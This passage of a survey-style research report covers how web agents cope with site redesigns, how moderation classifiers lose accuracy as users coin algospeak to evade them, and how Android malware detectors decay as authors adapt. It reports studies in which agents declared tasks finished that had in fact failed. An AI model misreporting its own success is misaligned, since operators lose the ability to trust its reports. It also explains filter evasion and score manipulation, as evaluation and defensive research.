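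Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more vulnerable to redesigns when they rely on images, but the evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma-3 12B, the only image-reading model from another family, had a spread across designs of 7.4 points with marked screenshots and 6.5 to 7.2 points with text. Its average success rate with marked screenshots was close to Qwen3-VL 8B's (11.0% and 11.9%), so the averages alone would not have shown which model was steadier. The tasks also favour text, because about three quarters of the goals need no visual information.

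A newer interface can make a frozen model more reliable. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two models the same tasks in four releases of each of six desktop programs. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%, partly because later releases offered single operations that replaced long chains of calls. The agents used the programs' APIs and never saw the screen, so the result doesn't show how changes in page layout affect agents.

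### Training on one design and on several

Visitors to a website generally can't keep using its old design after it changes. Different visitors may also see different versions of the same page. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled phone apps with content matched to different users, and agents' success on the same tasks differed by up to 9.3 points between users. Retraining the agent is an obvious remedy, and Ishmam and Marino tested it on small language models that read the accessibility tree.

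A stronger model, GPT-5, carried out the training goals on each design, and the small models were then trained to imitate its successful runs. The table gives the percentage success rates of one of the small models, Qwen-3 4B, on the test goals.

| Training data | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
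| Design 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Design 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design alone raised the model's score on that design by one point compared with the untrained model, but lowered it by 3 points on the third design, 5.5 on the fourth, 9 on the fifth and 10 on the sixth. Training on the fifth design alone raised the score there by 1.3 points and lowered it by more than 8 on the oldest. A company that retrained its agent on today's site and tested it only there would see a slight improvement, and would discover the losses on other designs only at the next redesign.

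Training on five designs raised the score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. The variety of designs may explain this gain, but the model also had about five times as many runs to learn from. Adding the sixth design to the training data raised the score on it to 38.5%. Scores on the other five designs also rose by 4 to 9 points, so familiarity with the sixth design can't explain the whole increase.

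Training on five of the designs did not help every model on the sixth. A version of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before acting fell from 29.5% to 27.9% on the sixth design after this training. Training it on the oldest design alone halved its score on that design, from 29.1% to 14.6%. Llama-3.1 8B improved from about 1% to 26.2% on the sixth design, but it could barely use a browser before training, so most of its gain probably came from learning basic browser use.

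Even when training raised the average, results still varied between designs. Ishmam and Marino define a "flip" as a goal that an agent achieves on at least one design and fails on at least one other. Training on all six designs lowered Qwen-3 4B's flip rate from 75% to 64%. Some of those flips would occur without any redesign, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on another with the same page.

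### Forgetting the earlier design

To imitate a company that retrains its agent at each redesign, Ishmam and Marino trained two models on the sixth design and then on the first. Both models' scores on the sixth design fell after the second round. The researchers suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier.

The harm may go beyond forgetting what the model learned in the first round of training. When a Qwen-3 4B that had not been fine-tuned before was trained only on the oldest design, its score on the sixth design fell from 23.0% to 12.9%. It had never trained on the sixth design, so narrow training can evidently damage abilities that a model already had.

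Training a model on old and new designs together, rather than one after the other, requires keeping the old examples. Other researchers have changed the training method. In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual rewards encourage a model to rely on fixed coordinates and element sizes, so they added rewards meant to keep it accurate as these change. *CGL* (2026) describes a method that removes the parts of each parameter update that conflict with what the model has already learned. Both methods outperformed earlier ones in tests.

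### Why plans carried over and clicks did not

Ishmam and Marino could have collected training runs on six designs by asking people to do every task six times. Recording each task once and replaying the clicks would not have worked, because a recorded action such as `fill('23', 'Biology')` refers to control 23 on one particular page. On another design, control 23 may be a link, or the search box may not exist until the agent clicks an icon.

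The researchers instead used one plan per goal, with steps such as typing "Biology" into the search box and then checking whether the article lists biophysics as a related page. The plan identifies the box by its purpose. GPT-5 received the plan and the current page and worked out the clicks for each design, including any extra ones. Language models drafted the plans, and a person corrected them using a single design. In a sample of 20 goals, correcting a plan took 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes for recording runs by hand.

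GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks with these plans, so one set of plans was enough to produce training runs for six designs. Because GPT-5 had also received the expected answer to each task, this result doesn't measure how well it copes with redesigns. In a smaller trial without the human corrections, it completed 60% to 70% of the tasks.

Training on runs from all six designs helped Qwen-3 4B only when the training included the reasoning behind the actions. The model's average score was 20.4% with no training and 18.5% after it learned only the actions. When it also learned to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes, it scored 37.7%.

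Ishmam and Marino compare scores across designs only for small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and even the best trained one failed most of the tasks. The researchers reconstructed the sites from archived pages with help from coding agents. The design changes are also larger than most deployed agents would face. For example, the encyclopedia's fourth design represents Wikipedia from 2005 to 2022, and an agent in use over those years would have faced no comparable redesign.

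### Changing one thing at a time

A complete redesign alters so much that it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) describes six Russian-language mock sites on which a single control can vary. On the hotel site, for example, a guest can choose a date from a pop-up calendar or type it into a box. Each page records events such as "check-in date selected" in the same form whichever control the visitor uses, so the request and the test of success stay the same. Of the 152 tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants. All but five of the variants change one setting, which in 12 cases is only a dark colour theme.

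This arrangement could show how much accuracy an agent loses when a calendar becomes a text box, but Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate scores for originals and variants. In their overall scores, Qwen3.8-27B completed 74% to 76% of tasks when it received the page's structure along with a screenshot, and 48% with screenshots alone.

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of different changes separately, across ten sites and 149 tasks. In one condition they resized, rotated and moved parts of the page. In another they cluttered the code with hidden elements and broken-up text. In two more, some controls needed a double click instead of a single click, with a notice on the page in only one of the two. The agents received both screenshots and HTML. The table shows the percentage of task checkpoints they passed.

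| Model | Original site | Altered layout | Altered code | Double click, with notice | Double click, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 51.5 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 53.7 | 55.2 | 39.4 | 28.9 |

People passed every checkpoint in every condition. A new rule for clicking hurt the agents far more than a new appearance did. The new rule is a concept change because the page looks the same but requires a different action. Without the notice, GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 of its 100 allowed steps, up from 66 on the original sites, while people needed less than one extra step. Few real sites would introduce such a rule, so the size of the drop is less informative than the contrast with the altered layouts.

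### Newer models and false reports of success

The strongest models in these tests came out in late 2025. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 519 tasks, each on a normal and an altered version of a site. The agents worked mainly from text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 72.1% on the normal versions to 44.5% on the altered ones, GPT-5.4's from 61.3% to 35.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 54.5% to 31.6%. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% at the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% at the second.

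Many of these alterations, such as network errors, phishing emails and false messages that a change had been saved, had nothing to do with design. The alterations closest to a redesign hid a control or blocked the usual route, so the agent had to find another. In this small group of tasks, the three models lost between 5 and 14 points, much less than they lost overall. But these tasks were also the hardest on the normal sites, so scores had less room to fall.

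In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that changes in appearance did less harm than other disturbances. They tested seven agent programs, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, with 42 kinds of everyday interference. Visual changes reduced task completion by 16% in relative terms, and delays and interruptions reduced it by 35%. Even when agents succeeded, they often took quite different routes, which could matter to a company that has approved a particular procedure. Interference also made unsafe actions more common. For the program using Claude, the share of runs with no unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Agents had only ten steps per task, so some may have failed because they had too few steps left to recover.

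An operator can't rely on the agent to report these failures. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the text-based agents usually failed by declaring a task finished when a required change was missing. On the altered sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. False "saved" messages account for part of this, but agents also over-reported success on the mock sites of Emelyanov and colleagues, which had no such messages. There, GPT-5.6-luna declared every task finished in one agent program but had completed 59% of them. In another program, it declared 64% finished and completed 62.5%. The agent program therefore affects how far an operator can trust such reports.

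Yin and colleagues recommend that agents reread the relevant part of the site before they stop. For instance, after submitting a return, an agent can open the order page and check whether the return appears there. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped this step, accepted a false confirmation and stopped after five steps, and the return was never registered.

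## Content moderation when users change their words

Platforms and newspapers use classifiers to find comments that may break their rules, such as hate speech, threats or medical misinformation. They then remove those comments, hide them or send them to a human moderator. Some people on social media deliberately choose their words to evade these classifiers.

### Two sources of new vocabulary

Some new vocabulary comes from ordinary language change. News events bring new topics (a population shift) and new targets of abuse, and old words gain new senses (a concept change). "Snowflake" became a political insult, but people still use it to talk about the weather. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 such English words, which have 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses between them.

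Other words, called algospeak, spread because a platform filters the usual ones. *Stronger Together* (Wong, 2025) gives the examples of "unalive", which can stand for "kill", "dead" or "suicide", and "seggs" for "sex". People use algospeak to discuss sensitive subjects as well as to abuse others, so using it doesn't by itself show bad intent.

In the notation used earlier, the writer's meaning $X$ stays the same while the written form $X^*$ changes, which resembles a recording shift. But people pick the form they expect the classifier $f$ to miss, so $P_t(X^* \mid X)$ depends on $f$. This shift is adversarial because deploying the model helps cause it, whereas American hospitals would have adopted ICD-10 whether or not anyone used a prediction model.

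*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that in 2016, users of the forum 4chan responded to Google's abuse classifier by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google. A classifier that learned to block those names would also have blocked ordinary posts about the companies.

Successful filtering also makes old training data less useful. Researchers have often collected examples of hate speech by searching for slurs, but Wong points out that a classifier learns little of use from these examples once platforms remove posts that contain slurs.

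### How much accuracy classifiers lose

The clearest measurement predates today's language models. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) used 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 16,850. They trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year and tested it on comments from the following eight months. They trained a second classifier on the same number of comments from the whole period, excluding the test comments. The table shows both classifiers' F1 scores.

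| Test month | Trained on first year | Trained on whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The first classifier's F1 fell by 0.182 and the second's by 0.121, so outdated training data alone did not cause much of the fall. The gap opened in March 2020, when comments filled with words such as "corona" and "lockdown" that were rare in the first classifier's training data. This was a sudden change of topic and provides little evidence about evasion. Average recall fell much less than F1, from 0.661 to 0.605 for the first classifier, so a changing mix of acceptable and rejected comments may explain part of the drop in F1. Justen and colleagues cite an earlier Italian study in which two classifiers lost 0.227 and 0.284 within six months.

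The more recent *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, mostly because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later data, which lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. One small model labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% of harmless posts to 36%. If neither error rate had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63. The study also did not test GPT-4o on language newer than its training data, which ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts.

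The same study tested new words more directly by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that meant the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9%. Since the meaning stayed the same, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever a model changed its verdict.

In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 for hate speech. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 88.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on those from 2013. This test runs backwards in time, from newer training data to older tweets, and the time gap may not have caused the lower score. GPT-5, with no training on the task, scored nearly the same (90.6 and 59.9), so the early tweets were probably harder to classify or contained less hate speech.

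Performance fell only slightly in another recent test. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity, and set it to catch at least 85% of toxic ones. It still caught 84.5% of toxic comments from 2017. These results do not support a single rate of decay, and none of them shows how much of the loss came from people avoiding filters.

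### Being understood and going undetected

People who disguise their words still want others to understand them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, a study from May 2026, describe this as a trade-off. They define algospeak as language whose surface form a speaker alters so that people can recover the meaning but automated moderation is less likely to detect it. Let $d$ be the amount of alteration. They model the share of readers who still understand the text as

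$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d - \beta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the point at which half the readers lose the meaning and $\alpha$ sets how steeply understanding falls. If $D(d)$ is the probability that the classifier flags the text, a writer who wants to reach people undetected tries to maximise $U(d)(1 - D(d))$. The level at which most readers can no longer follow a particular text is its "individual majority understandable modulation". The average of these levels over many texts is the "majority understandable modulation", or MUM.

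The researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had GPT-4o identify the words that most influenced its classification. A person then altered one to five of those words in seven ways, including respelling, abbreviation, paraphrase and code words, to produce 700 test sentences. Seven language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, first classified whether each sentence contained misinformation and then tried to reconstruct the original words.

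Detection fell significantly as alterations increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and understanding fell significantly in 33. Familiar respellings, such as a digit in place of a letter, did little to hide the text. Unfamiliar code words hid it better but also made it harder to understand sooner. All seven models stopped understanding the code words before they stopped flagging the sentences. GPT-4o mini, for example, failed to recover half of the words after an average of 0.85 code words, but it took 2.7 for it to miss half of the sentences as a classifier (3.7 according to another table in the paper).

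The experiment had no human readers, so it does not show whether people would also lose the meaning first, which would be reassuring. A model had to reproduce the original word almost exactly, whereas a person may need only the gist. Some of the missed detections also may not have been mistakes, because a sentence that no longer conveys a false claim is arguably not misinformation.

The experiment also tested code words that nobody had explained to the reader. Fillies and colleagues note that a community with more shared background can follow more alteration, which their formula represents as a larger $\beta$. Most people who see "unalive" often enough will learn what it means but a frozen classifier will not, so the trade-off improves for the writer as a substitute spreads.

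### Why a working word list wears out

The simplest remedy is to add new terms to a list of toxic words. Ali and colleagues started with 749 words and searched for others that appeared in similar contexts. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the suggestions. With the longest updated list, which had 1,433 words, a random forest's accuracy on tweets from 2016 and 2017 rose from 0.79 to 0.85. The system still missed a post that called people "halfwits", because the word was not on the list.

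A list also flags harmless uses of the words on it. One public list of slurs includes "India", which Ali and colleagues removed because their search would otherwise have suggested the names of other countries. But they count a post reading "typical sigma behavior" among their system's successes, although many readers would see nothing hateful in it. Franzese and colleagues cite an older study in which up to 76% of keyword matches were false positives when the task was to separate hate speech from merely offensive language.

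A trained classifier can make similar mistakes. Wong applied one trained on a 2017 collection of tweets to posts from New Zealand, and it labelled posts containing "bugger" and "digger" as hate speech. Wong attributes this to the letter sequences these words share with slurs in the training data.

False alarms can become a larger share of a word list's matches because abusive users switch words to avoid the list and harmless users have no reason to. In an invented example, 1,000 abusive posts a week use a certain code word, and 200 harmless posts use it in its ordinary sense. When the platform adds the word to its list, 83% of the flagged posts are abusive. Most of the abusive users then switch to another word, leaving 100 abusive posts a week that use the listed one. Now only 33% of the flagged posts are abusive, and the list misses the other 900 abusive posts. Removing the word would spare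 the harmless posts but let abusive users return to it undetected.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls algospeak a "self-compounding problem" because bans on terms lead to new terms. Some users also move on to images and sounds, which a word list cannot catch. Malware authors adapt to detectors in a similar way. A hospital that updates its code mappings has an easier task, because new diagnosis codes come with an official list and a start date.

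### Translating new terms into old ones

A compatibility layer can turn disguised text back into plain text before it reaches an old classifier. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a moderation system for gaming chat that replaces digits and symbols with the letters they resemble. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides Korean sentences in plain and disguised forms for testing whether models can undo the disguise.

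Unlike the Fahrenheit conversion, even simple character replacement can garble harmless text. The gaming system's rules change 1 to "i" and 5 to "s", so a score of 15 becomes "is". "Unalive", like an ICD-9 code with several counterparts, has more than one possible replacement. The layer must choose between "kill", "dead" and "suicide", and a platform may treat a threat very differently from a request for help. Replacing a company's name with the slur it once stood for would be worse, because nearly all posts that name the company are about the company. For such words, the layer has to use the rest of the sentence, so it needs its own language model.

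### Definitions in the prompt, and retraining

If the classifier is a language model, the platform can explain new terms in its prompt without retraining it. An early system, described in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), automatically added new derogatory terms and targets to its prompts. It improved detection by 10.59% to 88% over earlier methods on tweets about COVID-19, the attack on the US Capitol and the invasion of Ukraine.

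A definition gives the model a meaning to compare with the context, which a list entry does not. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) describes a system that searches Reddit comments for terms from a slang glossary. A language model then decides whether each comment uses the term in its slang sense. The task was harder when the model received the whole glossary instead of one definition, so it may help to supply only the entries that match a post. Someone also has to keep the definitions current. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) describes its definitions of queer slang as a snapshot from 2026 that the communities concerned may dispute or revise.

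Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tried to detect coded language without tracking individual words. Their prompt describes 11 general ways of encoding a meaning, such as changing the spelling or using a word that sounds similar. They tested it on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, 44.8% of which contained coded language. The table shows how accurately three models identified those posts.

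| Model | No description | Description of 11 methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Incomplete descriptions could reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 76.6% with one older scheme, developed for Chinese. The general description should stay useful longer than a list of code words, because a new code word often uses an old method. But the test measured only whether models could tell if a post contained coded language. A moderator also has to know whether a post containing "unalive" is a threat, a joke or a plea for help.

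Retraining can teach a classifier new words in context. Xin and colleagues updated their classifier with 800 labelled comments, mainly ones the old version was likely to misclassify or classified with low confidence. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.3%. When updated with 800 randomly chosen comments instead, it caught 85.0%. That comparison is doubtful, because the published error rates imply that half the test comments were toxic in one case and a third in the other.

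It is unclear whether a platform should keep its old examples when it retrains a classifier. Justen and colleagues suggest dropping them regularly, since outdated comments can mislead the classifier. In the Persian data, training on all ten years gave an average F1 of 79.0, compared with 63.5 for models trained and tested on a single year. But the combined training set was ten times as large, so the benefit may have come from its size.

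Even the model trained on all ten years rarely recognised hate speech that was expressed indirectly. Bokaei and colleagues report an F1 of about 84 on explicit hate speech but only 4.4 on implicit hate speech, which made up 7% of the hateful tweets. One tweet the model missed called for an execution by asking the targets what colour of rope they preferred. None of the tweet's words was hateful on its own, so adding a word to a list of hateful terms would not have helped.

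## Malware detectors against attackers who adapt

A malicious phone app may have no single feature that gives it away, so malware detectors add up many weak signs. These signs become less reliable over time because Android and ordinary apps change, and because malware authors alter their programs to escape detection.

### How a detector scores an app

An Android app comes as a package of files. One file, the manifest, lists the permissions the app asks for, such as access to the user's location, and the events it wants Android to report to it. Another holds the app's compiled code, which shows the operating-system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Drebin, a much-studied detector from 2014, reads these files without running the app. It records each possible feature $x_j$ as 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. Training gives each feature a weight $w_j$, and the app's score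 is

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. Drebin labels an app as malware if its score is zero or more.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, trained such a detector on apps from 2014 and listed some of its weights. Asking Android to report when the user unlocks the phone adds 0.80 to the score, and using an old cipher called DES adds 0.49. Containing Google's web address subtracts 0.44, offering to open links or files subtracts 0.46, and containing a certain Facebook address subtracts 0.60. A malicious app whose score depends only on the first two features would score 1.29, and the detector would catch it. If the attacker added the other three features, the score would fall to about −0.2 and the app would pass as harmless, with its harmful code unchanged.

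Angioni and colleagues also fitted a trend $m_j$ to the share of malware that had each feature. Multiplying this trend by the feature's weight, $w_j$, gives the rate at which the feature raises or lowers malware's average score. The share of malware containing Google's address, for example, rose by about 5 percentage points a month. Of the detector's 465,608 features, roughly 100 accounted for most of the decline. On apps from 2015 and 2016, the detector caught 76.4% of malware at first, 28.8% by the 16th month, and 45.3% by the 21st. The average score of harmless apps barely changed.

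The researchers then trained a version with a tight cap on the weights of those 100 features. It started below 70% but mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, until it dropped to 35.8% near the end of the test.

### How tests inflated the scores

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that unrealistic tests had inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors, which ran up to 0.99. Researchers usually shuffled apps from all years together, then trained a detector on some and tested it on the rest. Because malware comes in families of closely related programs, a shuffled training set is likely to include a relative of almost every malicious app in the test set, even from families that appeared years after a real detector's training would have ended.

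With shuffled data, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91. MaMaDroid, a detector that looks at which functions call which others, had 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Dates can also mislead if the malware is older than the harmless apps. Old malware can't call a function that Android introduced later, so a detector can do well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, treating that function as a sign of a harmless app.

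The share of malware in the test also affects a detector's score. Estimates for Android range from 6% to about 19% of apps, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%, but one well-known result came from a test with 86% malware. A hypothetical detector catches 70% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 70 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.65. If 900 are malicious, it raises 630 correct alarms and only 5 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.82 even though the detector hasn't changed.

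A high enough share of malware in the data can completely hide a detector's ageing. With 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 on the later years and MaMaDroid scored 0.96, but a program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

Pendlebury and colleagues drew up rules to prevent these errors. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

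### Four years of decline

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three flags, which probably made the test easier than real use.

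To summarise a detector's performance over time, they used the area under its performance curve, which they call AUT. If $f(k)$ is the detector's score in month $k$ and the test lasts $N$ months, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

If a detector's monthly scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the first two months average 0.8 and the last two average 0.6, so the AUT is the mean of those averages, 0.7. A detector that scored 0.7 every month, or one that improved from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, would have the same AUT. AUT therefore measures how well a detector did over the whole period, and readers need scores for shorter periods to see whether it declined.

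The table gives the AUT of the F1 score for each test year. Both detectors trained only on apps from 2014. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

On shuffled data, the same detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84. The decline was uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, recovered to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018 and then fell to 0.14 in the last quarter. The 2018 study had found that the neural network's performance declined more slowly, but over four years that advantage disappeared.

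Detectors for other kinds of file held up better. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents had 0.97, though over only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

### What each remedy costs

Kan and colleagues compared three remedies. The most thorough was to label every new app and retrain the detector each month. The second reduced the labelling work by labelling only the apps with the least certain classifications, those with scores closest to the boundary between harmless and malicious, and retraining on these. The third left the detector unchanged and used software called Transcendent to compare each app with labelled examples. Transcendent quarantined apps that fitted their predicted class poorly, instead of classifying them, so that a person could check them.

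| Remedy | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine (Drebin / DeepDrebin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1,993 | 0 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 10,052 | 0 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 50,355 | 0 |
| Label every app | 0.79 | 0.82 | 201,490 | 0 |
| Refuse to judge unfamiliar apps | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 |

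In Kan and colleagues' test, labelling 1% of apps, about 42 a month, brought nearly half the benefit of labelling them all. Labelling every app would have meant examining about 138 a day, and the test covered only a sample of apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 a day by hand. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google's app store. Labelling 1% of those would mean examining 100 a day, which is also more than 80.

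The retraining results also assume that correct labels are available within the month. Antivirus programs sometimes change their verdicts, and Kan and colleagues note that the verdicts take about a year to stabilize. A company that retrained every month would have to use less reliable labels than the researchers had.

Detectors that could leave apps unclassified quarantined 15% to 17% of them over four years. This meant roughly 15 to 18 times as many apps to check as labelling 1%, for a smaller improvement. Quarantining worked much better over the first two years, when it raised DeepDrebin's AUT from 0.64 to 0.78, about as much as labelling 25% of apps.

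Changing the training data needed no new labels but achieved less. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from 10% to 55%, the AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The detector missed about a fifth fewer malicious apps, but its false alarms almost quadrupled, from 3,201 to 12,053. The change did reduce the number of apps that the detector refused to classify and quarantined, from 29,391 to 10,891.

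### When a detector is sure and wrong

Selective labelling and refusal both work best when a detector is uncertain about the apps it misclassifies. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested this on ten detectors over 30 months to December 2024, updating them each month with 50 to 400 newly labelled apps. Setting aside the apps a detector was least certain about lowered the F1 score on the rest for most detectors, though Transcendent and one other method improved. One detector made many of its errors on apps that looked typical of its training data. An app that imitates a harmless one well would cause the same kind of error, because it would also resemble apps in the training data.

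Every detector's monthly F1 declined in this test despite the updates. But when Herzog and colleagues ran some of the detectors on three other datasets, they found a mild decline on one and no decline on the other two.

The method for choosing which apps to label also matters. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. A random forest that was never retrained caught 71.9% of Android malware, and one retrained on all the labels caught 83.1%. With 10% of the labels, the best methods reached 80.6%. With only 1%, choosing the apps whose classifications were least certain gave between 69.5% and 72.5%, so retraining either helped little or made detection worse. Choosing apps that were also different from one another gave 74.4%. The large gain that Kan and colleagues got from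 1% of labels may therefore not carry over to other detectors and datasets.

Retraining made a larger difference on Windows programs. The share of malware caught rose from 56.6% without retraining to 84.8% with retraining on 10% of the labels and 86.7% with retraining on all of them.

### Twelve years of apps

Two newer datasets cover 2013 to 2025, except 2015. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a detector made of many decision trees.

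| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

About 37% of the apps were malware, far more than *TESSERACT*'s rules allow, and the share varied from year to year. This distorts the F1 scores, but not the proportion of malware missed. A company that tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

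As well as reading apps' files, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 858,859 apps did when they ran in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and mapped which functions in each app called which others. LightGBM held up no better over time when it used sandbox behaviour than when it used the files, even though a program that steals messages has to read them somehow, whatever its files contain. Between the training period and the most distant years, its F1 fell from 0.916 to 0.357 with the files, from 0.852 to 0.253 with sandbox behaviour, and from 0.915 to 0.298 with the maps of function calls.

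Combining these sources gave 0.479 in the most distant years, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination for each test, so a company choosing in advance might do worse. They also kept only apps they could analyse in all three ways, about 57% of those they started with, so malware built to resist analysis may be missing from the results.

### Learning from its own verdicts

Because labeling apps by hand takes a lot of work, a detector could instead label new apps itself and retrain on the labels it is most confident about. But this can reinforce its own mistakes, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. If the detector misclassifies new malware as harmless, it trains on that wrong label and becomes even more confident that similar malware is harmless.

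Minnei and colleagues found that retraining only on labels the detector had assigned itself was generally worse than not retraining. On Windows programs, the share of malware caught fell from 56.6% to about 52% when the detector labelled 10% of the new programs, and to about 48% when it labelled 80%. Self-labelling helped when experts first labelled 1% or 2% of the apps and the detector retrained on those before labelling more.

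*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reported better results without new expert labels during the test. Its method, unrelated to the hospital method of the same name, has the detector label new apps itself. It uses separate confidence thresholds for harmless and malicious apps, because detectors lose confidence faster on malware, and adjusts them each month. It also trains the detector on artificial mixtures of apps to make it less overconfident. On Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021, a detector trained on apps from 2019 had an F1 of 0.449. Self-labelling raised it to 0.571, and retraining on correct labels raised it to 0.683.

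Self-labelling recovered about half of what correct labels could. But Alam and colleagues had tuned the method by trying 200 combinations of settings on six months of labelled apps from early 2020. A company without such data might choose thresholds that let self-poisoning start.

### Natural change or deliberate evasion

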